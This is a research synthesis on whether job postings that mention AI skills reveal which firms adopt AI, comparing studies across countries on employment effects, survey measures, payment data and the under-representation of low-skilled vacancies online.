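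Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Services-Led Growth*, analysed about 15.5 million postings for service jobs on India's largest job site from 2010 to 2019. Compared with official surveys, the site over-represented cities and white-collar industries such as IT and finance. The surveys did not measure AI use, so Copestake and colleagues could not check whether the firms that advertised for AI skills had adopted AI. Alekseeva and colleagues did not check this either, but cited the résumé comparison from an early version of the Babina study.

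If firms are reorganising around AI, their advertisements for other jobs should change too. In the United States, establishments with an AI exposure one standard deviation higher dropped close to one more previously listed skill per non-AI posting and added close to one more new skill, against averages of 4.7 skills dropped and 6.3 added. In Germany the change was tiny. An AI share one percentage point higher in 2015 was associated with a net loss of 0.01 other skills per vacancy by 2019.

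### Why the employment results differ

The same studies disagree about what happens to other jobs when a firm adopts AI.

| Study | Sample | Measure of AI | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | 1,052 listed US firms outside the technology sector, 2010–2018 | Growth in the share of employees who work on AI | Employment in company accounts | About 18% more growth for one standard deviation |
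| Jensen and Schneider | Private Danish firms with more than 20 employees, 2008–2019 | Share of postings that ask for digital skills | Employment in official registers | 0.6% higher one year after a rise of 10 percentage points |
| Peede and Stops | About 34,000 German establishments, 2015–2019 | AI share of advertised vacancies in 2015 | Employment in administrative records | No significant effect |
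| Acemoglu and colleagues | US establishments outside technology and business services, 2010–2018 | AI exposure | Non-AI postings | About 14% lower for one standard deviation |
| Copestake and colleagues | Indian service establishments outside IT and education, 2010–2019 | Growth in AI postings, predicted from AI exposure | Non-AI postings | Growth 3.61 percentage points lower for each 1% of additional growth in AI postings |

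The studies that found growth or no effect counted employees, while the two that found a decline counted postings, which can fall even when employment does not. Suppose a firm with 100 employees loses 20 in one year and advertises 20 jobs to replace them. If only 10 people leave the next year, the firm needs half as many postings to keep the same 100 employees.

Acemoglu and colleagues tried to estimate the effect on employment by adding up postings over the years and assuming that a constant share of workers left. They estimated that employment fell by 7.2 per cent for one standard deviation of exposure, about half the decline in postings. The estimate was so imprecise that there may have been no decline.

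Whether AI is measured by exposure or by postings matters even more for the US results. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared other hiring with AI postings rather than exposure, the relationship was positive. They mention this only in a footnote and an appendix, but it largely removes the apparent conflict with Babina and colleagues. Exposure accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the growth of AI postings, so the negative result concerns the small part of AI hiring that stems from an establishment's mix of tasks, where AI is most likely to replace workers. Most AI hiring has other causes, which may include plans to expand or to launch new products.

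Peede and Stops raise another difficulty with exposure. An establishment full of highly exposed jobs may have no AI at all, so a decline in its hiring could have some other cause. Acemoglu and colleagues have a partial answer. They found the decline between 2014 and 2018, when AI postings were growing rapidly, but not between 2010 and 2014. It also remained when they compared establishments within the same firm, although the estimate shrank from about 14 to 5 per cent.

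Evidence from India fits this explanation less well. Copestake and colleagues also used exposure for their main estimate, but in a separate test they matched establishments that had begun to advertise for AI skills with similar ones that never did. Non-AI postings fell in the first year after the first AI posting and fell further over the next two. A direct measure of AI hiring can therefore also be associated with a decline in non-AI postings, at least among white-collar employers on one job site.

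The size of the main Indian estimate is harder to believe. A similar calculation by Acemoglu and colleagues implies that 10 per cent more AI postings go with 3 per cent less non-AI hiring, about one twelfth of the Indian estimate. The Indian method assumes that exposure reduces other hiring only through AI postings. If exposed firms also bought AI software without advertising for specialists, the method would attribute the whole decline to the few firms that did advertise, and the estimate would be too large.

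Firm size probably explains part of the difference between the United States and Germany. In the smallest third of the listed US firms, Babina and colleagues found no link between AI hiring and employment growth after adjusting for other differences. In the largest third, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI hiring was associated with about 18 per cent more growth. Their overall result also gives more weight to firms with more employees. The typical German establishment with an AI posting had only 113 employees, and those without one were much smaller.

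A German establishment is also usually only part of a firm. If a manufacturer hires AI engineers in Munich and then expands its factory in Leipzig, the Munich site has AI postings but no growth. A firm-level study such as the Danish one would link the postings to the growth. But this cannot fully explain the different results, because Acemoglu and colleagues obtained similar estimates when they repeated their analysis for whole firms.

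The raw German figures are similar to those from the other countries. Establishments with an AI posting in 2015 grew by 13.3 per cent over the next four years, and the others by 7.8 per cent. However, the published averages imply that only about 90 of the 34,000 establishments had an AI posting, and these were larger and employed more highly qualified people. Peede and Stops found a weak link between growth and the AI share of vacancies, which disappeared once they adjusted for such differences. For an establishment with one AI vacancy out of five, their final estimate is 0.6 percentage points less growth over four years, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.8 points. The result is uncertain because so few establishments had AI postings, but it makes a growth effect as large as the raw gap unlikely.

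The mix of jobs sometimes changed even where total employment did not. Peede and Stops found slightly faster growth in highly complex jobs, which usually require a university degree and long experience, but the result was only marginally significant. In Denmark, digital hiring was associated with more managers, professionals, technicians and clerical staff, but not with significant changes in the number of sales and service workers, machine operators or people in elementary jobs. Hiring for data science and AI skills was associated with gains in even fewer occupations.

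None of these results can simply be scaled up to a whole economy. Acemoglu and colleagues found no relationship between AI exposure and employment across US industries or occupations, and Copestake and colleagues found no significant effect on total employment in Indian districts. Too few firms may have adopted AI to affect the totals, or other firms may have hired the people that AI adopters did not.

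### Plans, and firms that were growing anyway

One objection to all this work is that an advertisement shows only what a firm intends to do. The Philadelphia Fed's summary describes postings as a window into firms' "aspirations and ambitions". A firm that cannot find AI specialists may keep advertising for them, so its AI postings increase while its project makes no progress. A firm can also acquire a whole AI team without advertising, by buying a start-up.

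Babina and colleagues address the problems of unfilled jobs and acquisitions by using résumé data, which cover only people who took the job and include the staff of firms that the employer has bought. They also cite an industry estimate that acquisitions make up only about 10 per cent of firms' investment in AI. When they repeated their analysis with postings instead of résumés, they again found that AI-hiring firms grew faster. Unfilled jobs and acquisitions therefore do not seem to distort the results much for listed firms.

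But a résumé shows only that a firm hired someone. A bank that recruits ten machine-learning engineers and abandons their project a year later would count as an adopter by either measure. Babina and colleagues found that sales began to rise two to three years after firms hired AI workers, roughly as one would expect if the projects took time to complete. They also describe some projects, such as Caterpillar's use of AI to manage its inventory, but for most firms in the sample they could not see what the specialists had built.

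A growing firm advertises more jobs of every kind, including AI jobs, so its AI postings may be a result of growth rather than a cause. The usual remedy is to look at AI postings as a share of all the firm's postings instead of their number. If a retailer doubles its postings from 100 to 200 and its AI postings from 2 to 4, its AI share stays at 2 per cent. Jensen and Schneider rely on this argument.

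The AI share of a firm's postings fully accounts for growth only if the firm grows evenly. A retailer that expands its online business will probably raise its AI share, while one that opens more shops will lower it, so the share still depends partly on the kind of growth. The share is also erratic for small employers. The Danish firms placed about five postings a year on average, and if one more of those five is digital, the share changes by 20 percentage points. Such random variation usually makes a real relationship look weaker than it is.

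Several studies therefore also looked at timing. Neither Babina and colleagues nor Jensen and Schneider found that firms were already growing unusually fast before they increased their AI or digital hiring. Babina and colleagues also found that AI hiring from 2010 to 2015 predicted growth from 2015 to 2020, and that their results held after they accounted for earlier growth and investment in other technologies, such as robots.

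This makes it less likely that past growth explains the results, but it does little to account for plans to grow. A firm that intends to expand in three years may hire its AI team now. Jensen and Schneider concede that they cannot rule out such hidden causes and describe their results as associations rather than effects.

Babina and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of AI hiring on growth by using differences in hiring that were unrelated to firms' own plans. Some firms had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research. When commercial interest in AI took off after 2012, these firms could find AI graduates more easily than others. They hired more AI workers and grew faster, although they had not grown faster than other firms before 2010. This is the best evidence in these studies that AI hiring contributed to growth. The same graduates could also have brought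 other valuable skills, so Babina and colleagues checked that the universities' general strength in computer science did not explain the result.

Alekseeva and colleagues' results suggest that the occupation an AI posting is for also matters. They followed 1,302 listed US firms from 2010–2011 to 2017–2018. Sales and investment grew faster at firms whose share of AI postings rose more. This link came mostly from postings for managers with AI skills, while AI postings for IT specialists had no consistent relationship with performance.

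Their explanation is that a manager has to decide which problems AI should solve and reorganise the work around it. But a firm may instead look for managers who understand AI only after its first projects have succeeded. Either way, the finding complicates the simple argument that advertisements for specialists show adoption. An advertisement for a machine-learning engineer may be a good sign that a project has begun, but it seems to be a poor guide to whether the project will succeed.

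### Whether the signal still works

All these comparisons come from a time when firms mostly used AI to predict and classify. The US résumé data end in 2018 and the Danish spending data in 2016. Jensen and Schneider note that the postings in their 2026 study, which run to 2019, largely predate generative AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026) studied 14 million postings by Chinese listed firms from 2018 to 2022. They examined how a firm's accumulated AI patents affected its advertisements, so their study does not test whether AI postings reveal adoption. But their results cast doubt on the assumption that all firms describe their jobs equally thoroughly. Firms with more AI patents listed more skills, both those usual for the occupation and others, and used fewer vague phrases such as "familiar with". To support a causal interpretation, the researchers used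 differences in how readily individual patent examiners approved applications, which firms could not control.

The way firms write advertisements could exaggerate the difference in AI use between adopters and other firms. Suppose two firms are each hiring an analyst for the same work, which includes some machine learning. The firm with AI patents lists fifteen skills, including machine learning, while the other asks for "relevant analytical experience". Only the first advertisement counts as an AI posting, so part of the gap in the firms' AI posting shares comes from wording rather than use of AI.

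Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Wiles and Horton that employers given job-post drafts written by generative AI posted more jobs but described them less informatively. If such drafts become common, researchers will have more postings to analyse, but each may contain less information about the employer's plans.

Many firms no longer need specialists to start using AI. Alekseeva and colleagues' argument assumes that AI must be adapted to each firm. That is still true for a bank that trains a fraud detector on its own transactions or connects AI agents to its customer records. But a bank that buys its staff access to a general-purpose chatbot may not need to recruit anyone. AI postings are therefore probably still a useful sign that a firm is building or adapting AI systems, but they have become a worse guide to which firms use AI at all.

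Many AI postings are now for people who will use AI rather than build it. Such a posting suggests that the firm uses AI, or wants to, but not that it has a technology project. Researchers studying these projects would do better to count postings for developers separately, as PwC does.

Some recent studies, such as Liu and Webber's, still infer from job postings whether a firm uses AI. This may well be right for firms that ask for AI expertise, but some firms in the comparison group probably use AI too. If so, the estimated difference between the groups reflects the effect of hiring AI experts, or of using AI more intensively, rather than the effect of using AI at all. A new comparison of postings with résumés or software purchases, using data from 2023 onwards, would show how far these measures have diverged.

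## AI use that leaves no trace in an advertisement

A firm can start using AI without advertising a job that asks for AI skills. Suppose a small accountancy practice wants AI to read its clients' invoices. It could send bookkeepers on a course, subscribe to accounting software with an AI feature, or pay a consultant to set up a system. Its staff may also have started pasting invoices into a chatbot before the partners decided anything.

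### Adoption without hiring

Few firms hire new staff in order to use AI. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that state's responses to extra questions about AI in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) in the winter of 2025–26. Of the firms that used AI, 1 per cent had hired new staff for it, 16 per cent had trained current staff and 63 per cent had made no operational changes. Figures for a single state are imprecise, but national results from the first round of these questions, two years earlier, were similar. About 2 per cent of AI-using firms had hired staff trained in AI, 21 per cent had trained current staff, and 8 per cent had used vendors or consultants.

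These figures somewhat understate AI hiring. According to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, the question covered only the previous six months, so a firm that had recruited its AI team a year earlier would not count. The survey also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, although the bank is much more likely to recruit specialists. Still, most firms evidently start using AI with their existing staff.

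Buying an AI tool can reduce a firm's technical advertising. GitHub Copilot is a subscription tool that suggests code to programmers as they type. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) estimates that adopting it cut technical hiring from about 55 people a quarter per firm to between 39 and 51, depending on the method. The firms also posted fewer technical jobs. Their advertisements stayed online as long as before, which suggests that the firms wanted fewer people, not that they had trouble finding them. Many AI postings are for technical jobs, so a firm could use more AI but post fewer AI jobs. This matters most outside the technology sector, where many large US firms mainly use AI services rather than build them, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026).

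Chatbots have spread AI use to jobs outside IT. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) analysed more than 17 million messages from over 1,500 organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organisations. People in many kinds of job and at all levels of seniority used it, and early-career workers used it especially heavily. Advertisements for their jobs need not have mentioned ChatGPT, because new employees can learn to use it at work. However, the organisations that pay for it are not typical employers. Among listed US companies, they were mostly larger and spent more on research than those that had not adopted it.

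Some workers use AI even though their firm has not formally adopted it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used national BTOS responses from the winter of 2025–26 and found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function, while 23 per cent had employees who used it for work tasks. Part of that difference may arise because the first question covered two weeks and the second six months. A firm whose staff tried a chatbot in September and then gave it up would count only in the second figure.

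Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, doubts that unapproved AI use still explains much of the difference between surveys of firms and surveys of workers, because executives themselves now report high rates of use. Management approval makes little difference to job-posting data, because an employer that gives all its staff a chatbot has no more need to mention it in an advertisement than to mention email.

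*Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment with German employers, suggests that plans to adopt AI also have little immediate effect on recruitment. Giving employers information about automation raised the share planning to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points, but did not change how likely they were to post a vacancy over the next four months. But four months is a short time, and some employers may not have carried out their plans.

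For reasons like these, Peede and Stops call their measure a lower bound on the number of German establishments working with AI. They cite a survey by Rammer and colleagues, in which the largest group of AI-using establishments relied mainly on AI developed by others. An establishment that buys AI may still need to hire someone to maintain or retrain it, but it can also pay the supplier to do this.

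The measure is a lower bound only if it misses more AI users than it wrongly includes. The doubtful terms in the German dictionary may have produced some false positives, but the dictionary identifies so few establishments that the missed users very probably outnumber those wrongly included. Peede and Stops contrast their measure with patent-based exposure scores, which they regard as an upper limit because cost or legal obstacles may keep a firm from using AI even where it could do the work.

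### The gap between 5.5 and 10 per cent

Liu and Webber compare job postings with survey responses for the United States. In 2025, 5.5 per cent of firms had an AI posting, while 10 per cent of the businesses in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) said they had used AI. Liu and Webber note that many workers use AI although their job description does not require it, so firms with AI postings are probably unusually intensive users.

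Advertisements probably reveal far fewer than half of the firms that use AI. Comparing the two percentages gives a figure of about half, but they refer to different groups of firms. The 5.5 per cent is a share of firms in Lightcast's database, all of which have advertised online, while the BTOS covers employers of every size outside farming, including many small ones that seldom advertise.

Liu and Webber's data for September 2023 to November 2025 contain about 1.05 million firms, of which about 80,000 had an AI posting at some point. The United States has around six million firms, according to the economist John Haltiwanger in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). At a 10 per cent rate of AI use, about 600,000 of them use AI. Even if all 80,000 firms with an AI posting used AI, they would make up only about one in seven or eight AI-using firms. This is a rough estimate, since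 Lightcast and the Census Bureau may define a firm differently.

The two measures also cover different periods, which raises the postings figure relative to the BTOS figure. A firm counts towards the 5.5 per cent if it had at least one AI posting during the year, but it counts as an AI user in the BTOS only if it used AI in the previous two weeks.

### How wording and weighting change the survey figure

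The 10 per cent figure depends on how the Census Bureau worded its question. Until November 2025, the BTOS asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The bureau then changed this to "in any of its business functions", and the share of firms answering yes rose from about 10 to 17 per cent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). A furniture maker that used a chatbot to write its catalogue might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Manufacturers were among the firms most affected. Allen's figures imply that their rate rose from roughly 5 to 12 per cent, while the rate in professional services rose from about 23 to 33 per cent.

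If Liu and Webber had used the new question, they would have compared 5.5 per cent with 17 per cent instead of 10 per cent, although neither the firms nor their advertisements had changed. They ended their analysis in November 2025 because the new question broke the series.

The European Union's survey is broader still, asking whether a firm uses any of eight AI technologies for any purpose. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. The St. Louis Fed applied this ratio to the 7 per cent of US firms that reported using AI in production in early 2025, and estimated that about 34 per cent used it for some purpose. But when the Census Bureau broadened its question, the share of US firms reporting AI use less than doubled.

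The St. Louis Fed suggests that the new US question still misses some use, because respondents who see a list of specific technologies recall things they would not otherwise think of as AI. But some American firms may have interpreted the old question broadly and already counted AI used in marketing or accounting, in which case the European ratio would overstate the true US rate.

Survey figures also depend on whether researchers count firms or workers. Suppose a town has ten employers: a hospital with 910 staff and nine shops with 10 each. Only the hospital uses AI, and 300 of its staff use it themselves. The adoption rate is 10 per cent if each employer counts equally, 91 per cent if employers are weighted by staff numbers, and 30 per cent if it is measured as the share of workers who use AI. If the hospital bought its AI from a supplier and has never advertised for AI skills, the share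 of employers with an AI posting is zero.

Figures from US surveys in late 2025 and early 2026 vary almost as widely. The highest comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Atlanta Fed questions senior executives. The respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey are individuals.

| Survey | Period | What it counts | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, old question | October 2025 | Firms that use AI in producing goods or services | about 10% | St. Louis Fed |
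| BTOS, new question | December 2025 | Firms that use AI in any function | about 18% | Allen |
| BTOS, new question | November 2025 to January 2026 | As above, but weighted by employment | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI at work | about 41% | Allen |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Firms that use AI, weighted by employment | about 78% | Allen |

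Allen attributes much of the gap between 18 and 78 per cent to differences in weighting and in the kinds of firm sampled. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 per cent of US firms but employ 56 per cent of the workforce, and they are the most likely to use AI. But weighting by employment explains only part of the gap, because it raises the BTOS figure only to 32 per cent.

The choice of industries probably explains much of the rest. Haltiwanger, who works with the Census Bureau on the BTOS, says it also shows adoption rates of 50 to 70 per cent among larger firms in AI-intensive sectors, and that the executive surveys have a similar mix of firms. Executives may also feel under pressure to report that they use AI. But about a tenth of BTOS respondents say they do not know, and only around 10 per cent of the businesses asked took part in the winter survey. That still produced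 about 117,000 responses, compared with roughly 1,000 firms in the Atlanta Fed's study.

The BTOS figure that counts every firm equally is the most suitable one to compare with the share of firms that have an AI posting. Comparing the 5.5 per cent with the 78 per cent would make the gap look enormous, but much of it would arise because the first figure counts firms equally and the second weights them by their number of staff. Finding out how many people work with AI requires a survey of workers.

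### Danish surveys and payment records

Denmark has some of the best evidence on which firms adopt AI, because researchers there can link survey answers to official records of each firm's staff. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) uses surveys conducted in 2023 and 2024 of private firms with at least five employees. About 2,300 firms responded in the first year and 1,900 in the second. By autumn 2024, roughly half of the responding firms used generative AI.

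Firms with many graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were more likely to adopt what Pulito and colleagues call core AI, such as machine learning and machine vision, while those with many graduates in other subjects were more likely to adopt generative AI. The staff records date from 2022, so these differences existed before the adoption that the surveys measured. Some firms may also have hired AI specialists, but the pattern fits the idea that many adopted generative AI because it suited their existing staff.

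Firms that use only generative AI have less need to recruit specialists, so job postings are more likely to miss them than other AI users. As a result, postings will make AI adoption look more technical than it is.

Payment records can reveal AI purchases that job advertisements miss. When the Atlanta Fed (2026) asked firms how much they spent on AI, it told them to include software, subscriptions, hardware, training and IT support, and a firm can buy most of these without recruiting anyone. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) draws on payment records from 21,559 US firms that use Ramp's corporate cards and bill-payment service. It counts a firm as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, which excludes one-off experiments by employees.

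All three authors work for the companies that supplied the data, two for Ramp and one for Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce records from online professional profiles. They acknowledge that the firms in their sample are probably more interested in technology than most, and the sample's adoption rate is closer to those in the executive surveys than to the BTOS rate. The data are better for dating a firm's first sustained purchase of AI than for estimating how many US firms use it. The study linked payments to the number of employees rather than to job advertisements, so it does not show how many of the paying firms had an AI posting.

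Payment data also miss some AI use. A bookkeeper with a free chatbot account leaves no payment record, and neither does a firm whose office software includes AI at no extra charge. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* found that 36.8 per cent of businesses paid OpenAI but only 4.3 per cent paid Google. The Google figure is probably too low, according to the paper, because many firms get Gemini free with Google Workspace.

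*Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) uses mentions of generative AI in Lightcast postings to measure how far jobs involve it. It checks this measure against what companies in each industry tell investors in earnings calls, and the two correspond closely. This supports using postings to rank industries, but not to estimate how many firms use AI, because a company that has bought a routine chatbot subscription may not think it worth mentioning to investors or applicants.

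### Why low-skilled advertisements list few skills

Some advertisements do not mention AI because they mention hardly any skills. A restaurant that needs a dishwasher tonight has little reason to write a long description, because applicants know roughly what the job involves and can learn the rest on the first shift. Applicants probably care more about the pay, hours and location. A hospital that needs a radiographer, by contrast, has to specify the qualification and may well name the equipment.

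Even when employers describe manual work, the data capture it less well than professional work. Fernandez Macias and Sostero (2024) argue in *Skewed signals?* that online advertisements cover formal and standardised skills better than others, and that these skills are typical of professional occupations. A standardised skill has a recognised name, such as "SQL" or "financial auditing", which employers can put in an advertisement and software can match to a list. A furniture remover's skill at getting a wardrobe round a bend in the stairs has no such name, so the employer will probably leave it out or write "physically fit", which describes something else.

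In *The Professional Lens* (2021), the same researchers, Sostero and Fernandez-Macias, had already distinguished between how well online advertisements represent occupations and how well they represent the tasks within them. A database could list every dishwashing vacancy in the country and still contain almost no information about what dishwashers do.

The length of the list affects the AI posting share even if nothing else differs. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 skills that employers list are AI skills, spread at random over all jobs. The chance that a posting contains at least one is:

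1 − 0.997ⁿ, where n is the number of skills in the posting

A posting that lists 14 skills, about the US average, has a 4.1 per cent chance of mentioning an AI skill, compared with 0.9 per cent for one that lists 3. The longer advertisements would appear to show more than four times as much demand for AI only because they list more skills. An average of 13 or 14 skills per posting hides this effect because it combines detailed professional advertisements with almost empty ones.

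Peede and Stops found that the AI share in Germany was much larger for highly complex jobs than at any other skill level. Most of that difference is probably real, since few low-skilled jobs require skills such as training neural networks. But sparse text in advertisements for low-skilled jobs would widen the measured gap. Researchers are most likely to miss minor uses of AI, such as a stockroom assistant asking a chatbot to draft orders, because a three-line advertisement leaves out such details.

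Fernandez Macias and Sostero also warn of social desirability bias, the tendency of advertisements to over-emphasise positive and soft attributes. For example, an employer may ask for enthusiasm and creativity in a job that offers little scope for either. They therefore suggest that part of the apparent growth in demand for soft skills may come from the way employers write advertisements.

The same bias could affect mentions of AI. A firm may mention AI to appear modern, but it has much less reason to tell applicants that software will time their work.

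### AI that directs the worker

AI can change a job without the job requiring AI skills. In a warehouse, for example, AI software might forecast the day's orders, determine how many people to call in, route each of them between the shelves and compare their speed with a target. The workers follow instructions on a handheld screen, as they may have done before the company introduced AI. The pace and supervision of the work have changed, but the employer can use the same advertisement. The same is largely true for a delivery driver whose route comes from an AI system.

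Employers do occasionally mention such systems, as in the advertisements for drivers in Indeed's US sample that refer to load matching. A researcher who searches only for AI skills would normally exclude these jobs, and would be correct to do so. But a low share of postings that mention AI skills does not show that AI has no effect on drivers.

Burger King is testing a chatbot called Patty, based on OpenAI's technology, in 500 restaurants, according to Kelly Education's *Technology & innovation*. Employees talk to it through a headset, and it can collect data on how friendly they are. Burger King could advertise for friendly staff in the same words whether or not its restaurants used the chatbot.

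Available surveys suggest that AI is less common in low-wage industries, though not absent. In the BTOS questions from the winter of 2025–26, 13 per cent of US retailers, 8 per cent of transport firms and 5 per cent of agricultural firms used AI, compared with 38 per cent in the information sector. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the rate in retail was around 14 per cent by early May 2026, compared with 19.8 per cent for all firms. Haltiwanger describes restaurants, hotels and warehouses as lagging in AI use. Bonney and colleagues found that production and distribution were among the business functions where firms were least likely to use AI. In Denmark, the workers who were aware of AI at their workplace were mainly managers and the highly skilled.

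However, none of these surveys directly tested whether AI manages low-wage workers. A chain with 500 restaurants counts as one firm in the main BTOS figures, the same as a single café. The person who answers for a firm may not think of scheduling or routing software as AI. The BTOS also asks whether employees used AI to "assist" with their tasks, which hardly describes a warehouse worker whose speed an AI system measures. AI could also draw up a Danish shop assistant's rota without the assistant knowing. The surveys are therefore better evidence that low-wage workers seldom use AI themselves than that AI seldom affects their work.

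### Advertisements written with AI

Employers also use AI to write advertisements, which changes the text that researchers analyse. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated the share of text in LinkedIn job postings that AI had written or modified. That share approached 10 per cent for engineering and sales jobs, and had levelled off or fallen slightly by October 2023. It has probably risen a good deal since then. In the winter of 2025–26, 85 per cent of US firms using generative AI used it for writing and editing, its most common use.

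AI could make advertisements for low-skilled jobs longer without making them more informative. A manager can type "cleaner, evenings, city centre" into a chatbot and get a full page that lists attention to detail, time management and knowledge of safety rules as requirements. Software that extracts skills will find several in an advertisement that might otherwise have listed none. But the chatbot has added requirements that are common in advertisements for cleaners, which may not be what this employer wants. If the number of skills in such postings has grown since 2023, researchers cannot assume that the jobs have become more demanding.

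*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* found that younger firms were quicker than older ones to use AI to write their postings. If a start-up's advertisements list more skills than those of an established competitor, part of the difference may come from the writing tool.

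## Why low-skilled vacancies are under-represented

Employers can fill many low-skilled vacancies without publishing an advertisement. A low-skilled vacancy is one for work that needs no formal qualification or only brief training. A café that needs a kitchen porter can ask its staff whether they know anyone, put a sign in the window or ring someone who came in looking for work last week. These methods cost little and may take only a day or two. A factory that needs a hydraulics engineer could use them too, but would be much less likely to reach someone qualified.

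### How employers choose where to recruit

Much depends on how many people can do the job. Suppose that the café and the factory can each reach 50 job seekers through their staff and neighbours. The chance that at least one of them is suitable is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰, where p is the share of job seekers who can do the work

If one job seeker in ten can do the café's work, its chance of finding a suitable worker is 99.5 per cent, so it has little to gain from advertising. If only one in 1,000 can do the factory's work, its chance is about 5 per cent. An online advertisement that reaches 5,000 job seekers would raise the factory's chance to more than 99 per cent.

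Australian employers recruit roughly as this reasoning predicts. *Finding “the One”* (2026), a government report by Jobs and Skills Australia, draws on telephone interviews with about 1,000 employers a month. It compares how employers recruited in 2025 for jobs they found hard to fill and for other jobs. Employers could name more than one recruitment method.

| Method | All employers | Difficult to fill | Not difficult to fill |
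|---|---|---|---|
| Online job board | 58% | 73% | 46% |
| Word of mouth | 25% | 26% | 25% |
| Social media | 19% | 28% | 13% |
| Recruitment agency or government service | 13% | 20% | 8% |
| Direct approach by a job seeker | 12% | 5% | 18% |
| Company website | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| Sign in the window | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The order in which employers try recruitment methods suggests that difficulty filling a job often leads them to advertise online, though Jobs and Skills Australia does not claim this. Among employers that used a job board along with other methods, 31 per cent had tried something else first. For labourers' jobs the figure was 40 per cent. The low-skilled vacancies on job boards are therefore probably not typical, because they include many that employers had failed to fill by cheaper means.

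Informal methods also seem to work well. Among employers that had filled at least one vacancy, 29 per cent had used word of mouth and 24 per cent had hired someone that way, compared with 17 and 7 per cent for social media. However, this comparison overstates how well informal methods work, since an employer who hired an employee's friend without ever asking around may mention word of mouth only because it led to a hire.

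Employers advertise online for reasons besides a scarcity of candidates. In Australia, they rely heavily on job boards to recruit clerical workers, who are easy to find, but make little use of them for construction and mining labourers, who are hard to find. Employers probably also consider where candidates look for work. Office workers may check job boards regularly, while labourers may hear about jobs from colleagues.

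Employers also advertise different low-skilled jobs in different ways. Job-board use is low for cleaners, kitchen assistants, factory process workers, farm workers and sales assistants, but high for storepersons, who work in warehouses. In takeaway food, about 60 per cent of employers that had filled a vacancy had done so through the company's own website. A database that relies on job boards would miss many of these jobs, but one that collects postings from company websites could include them.

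Some highly skilled jobs also go unadvertised. Napierala and colleagues point out that leading technology companies may receive so many unsolicited applications that they do not publish all their vacancies. This narrows the gap in coverage between high-skilled and low-skilled work, but few employers are well known enough to recruit this way.

### Small firms, rural areas and shared advertisements

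A small firm has less reason to advertise online than a large one, whatever the job. Someone has to learn how the job board works, write the advertisement and sort through the applications. A supermarket chain can spread this effort over hundreds of hires, but a corner shop may hire one person a year. Online job boards have cut the cost of advertising by up to 80 per cent, according to British estimates that Indeed Hiring Lab cites, but a shopkeeper still has to read the applications.

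Reliable figures on online recruitment by firm size are scarce. Napierala and colleagues report that 62 per cent of large European enterprises and 29 per cent of small ones used social media to recruit in 2019. *Enhancing taxonomy-based extraction*, a later article from the same European project, repeats these percentages as if they covered online recruitment in general. Napierala and colleagues also give an average of 16 per cent for all companies, which is lower than the figure for either group, so the percentages must refer to different sets of firms. They still suggest that large firms recruit online more than small ones, but they are weaker evidence of how much more.

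The Australian survey covers mainly employers with at least five staff, so it probably overstates how many employers use job boards. It also counts employers rather than vacancies, so the 58 per cent does not measure the share of vacancies that job boards cover.

Employers in Australia's major cities use job boards heavily, while those in regional and remote areas use them less and rely more on social media and, in more remote areas, on word of mouth. Employers outside the major cities also have more difficulty finding staff, so a shortage of workers alone does not explain who uses job boards. A job board may do little to help a remote farm if few of the people who see its ads are willing to move there.

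In Europe, Napierala and colleagues found that capital cities and industrial regions tended to be over-represented in their country's postings and rural regions under-represented. They suggest that rural areas may have a different mix of jobs, weaker digital skills or employers who can approach candidates directly. A similar gap could exist in the US, even though Burning Glass, the company that became Lightcast, found a 98 per cent correlation between the distributions of its postings and of employment across states. That correlation arises mostly because states with more jobs have more postings. It would remain high even if the database missed half the rural vacancies in every state.

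Job-posting data also undercount low-skilled vacancies when employers hire several people through one advertisement. Suppose a city has 100 vacancies for cleaners and 100 for accountants, and employers advertise 50 of the cleaning jobs and 90 of the accounting jobs online. If each cleaning advertisement covers 2.5 vacancies on average and each accounting advertisement covers one, there will be 20 postings for cleaners and 90 for accountants. Cleaners then make up half of the vacancies but only 18 per cent of the postings. Counting the vacancies behind each advertisement would raise their share to 36 per cent (50 ÷ 140). The rest of the gap arises because employers advertised fewer of the cleaning jobs online.

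Commercial databases rarely include the number of vacancies each advertisement covers. Carnevale, Jayasundera and Repnikov (2014), in *Understanding Online Job Ads Data*, give the example of an employer that hires five sales representatives through one advertisement, and they call for research into how common this is. Burning Glass mentions "perpetually open positions" as one reason its data contain too few construction jobs.

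### Coverage by education in the United States in 2013

The best-known estimates of coverage by skill level are more than a decade old. Carnevale and colleagues compared Burning Glass postings with official statistics for the United States in 2013. They estimated that employers posted 60 to 70 per cent of all job openings online, but the share varied with the education that the job required:

| Education required | Estimated share of openings posted online |
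|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 80–90% |
| Some college or a two-year associate's degree | 30–40% |
| High-school diploma | 40–60% |

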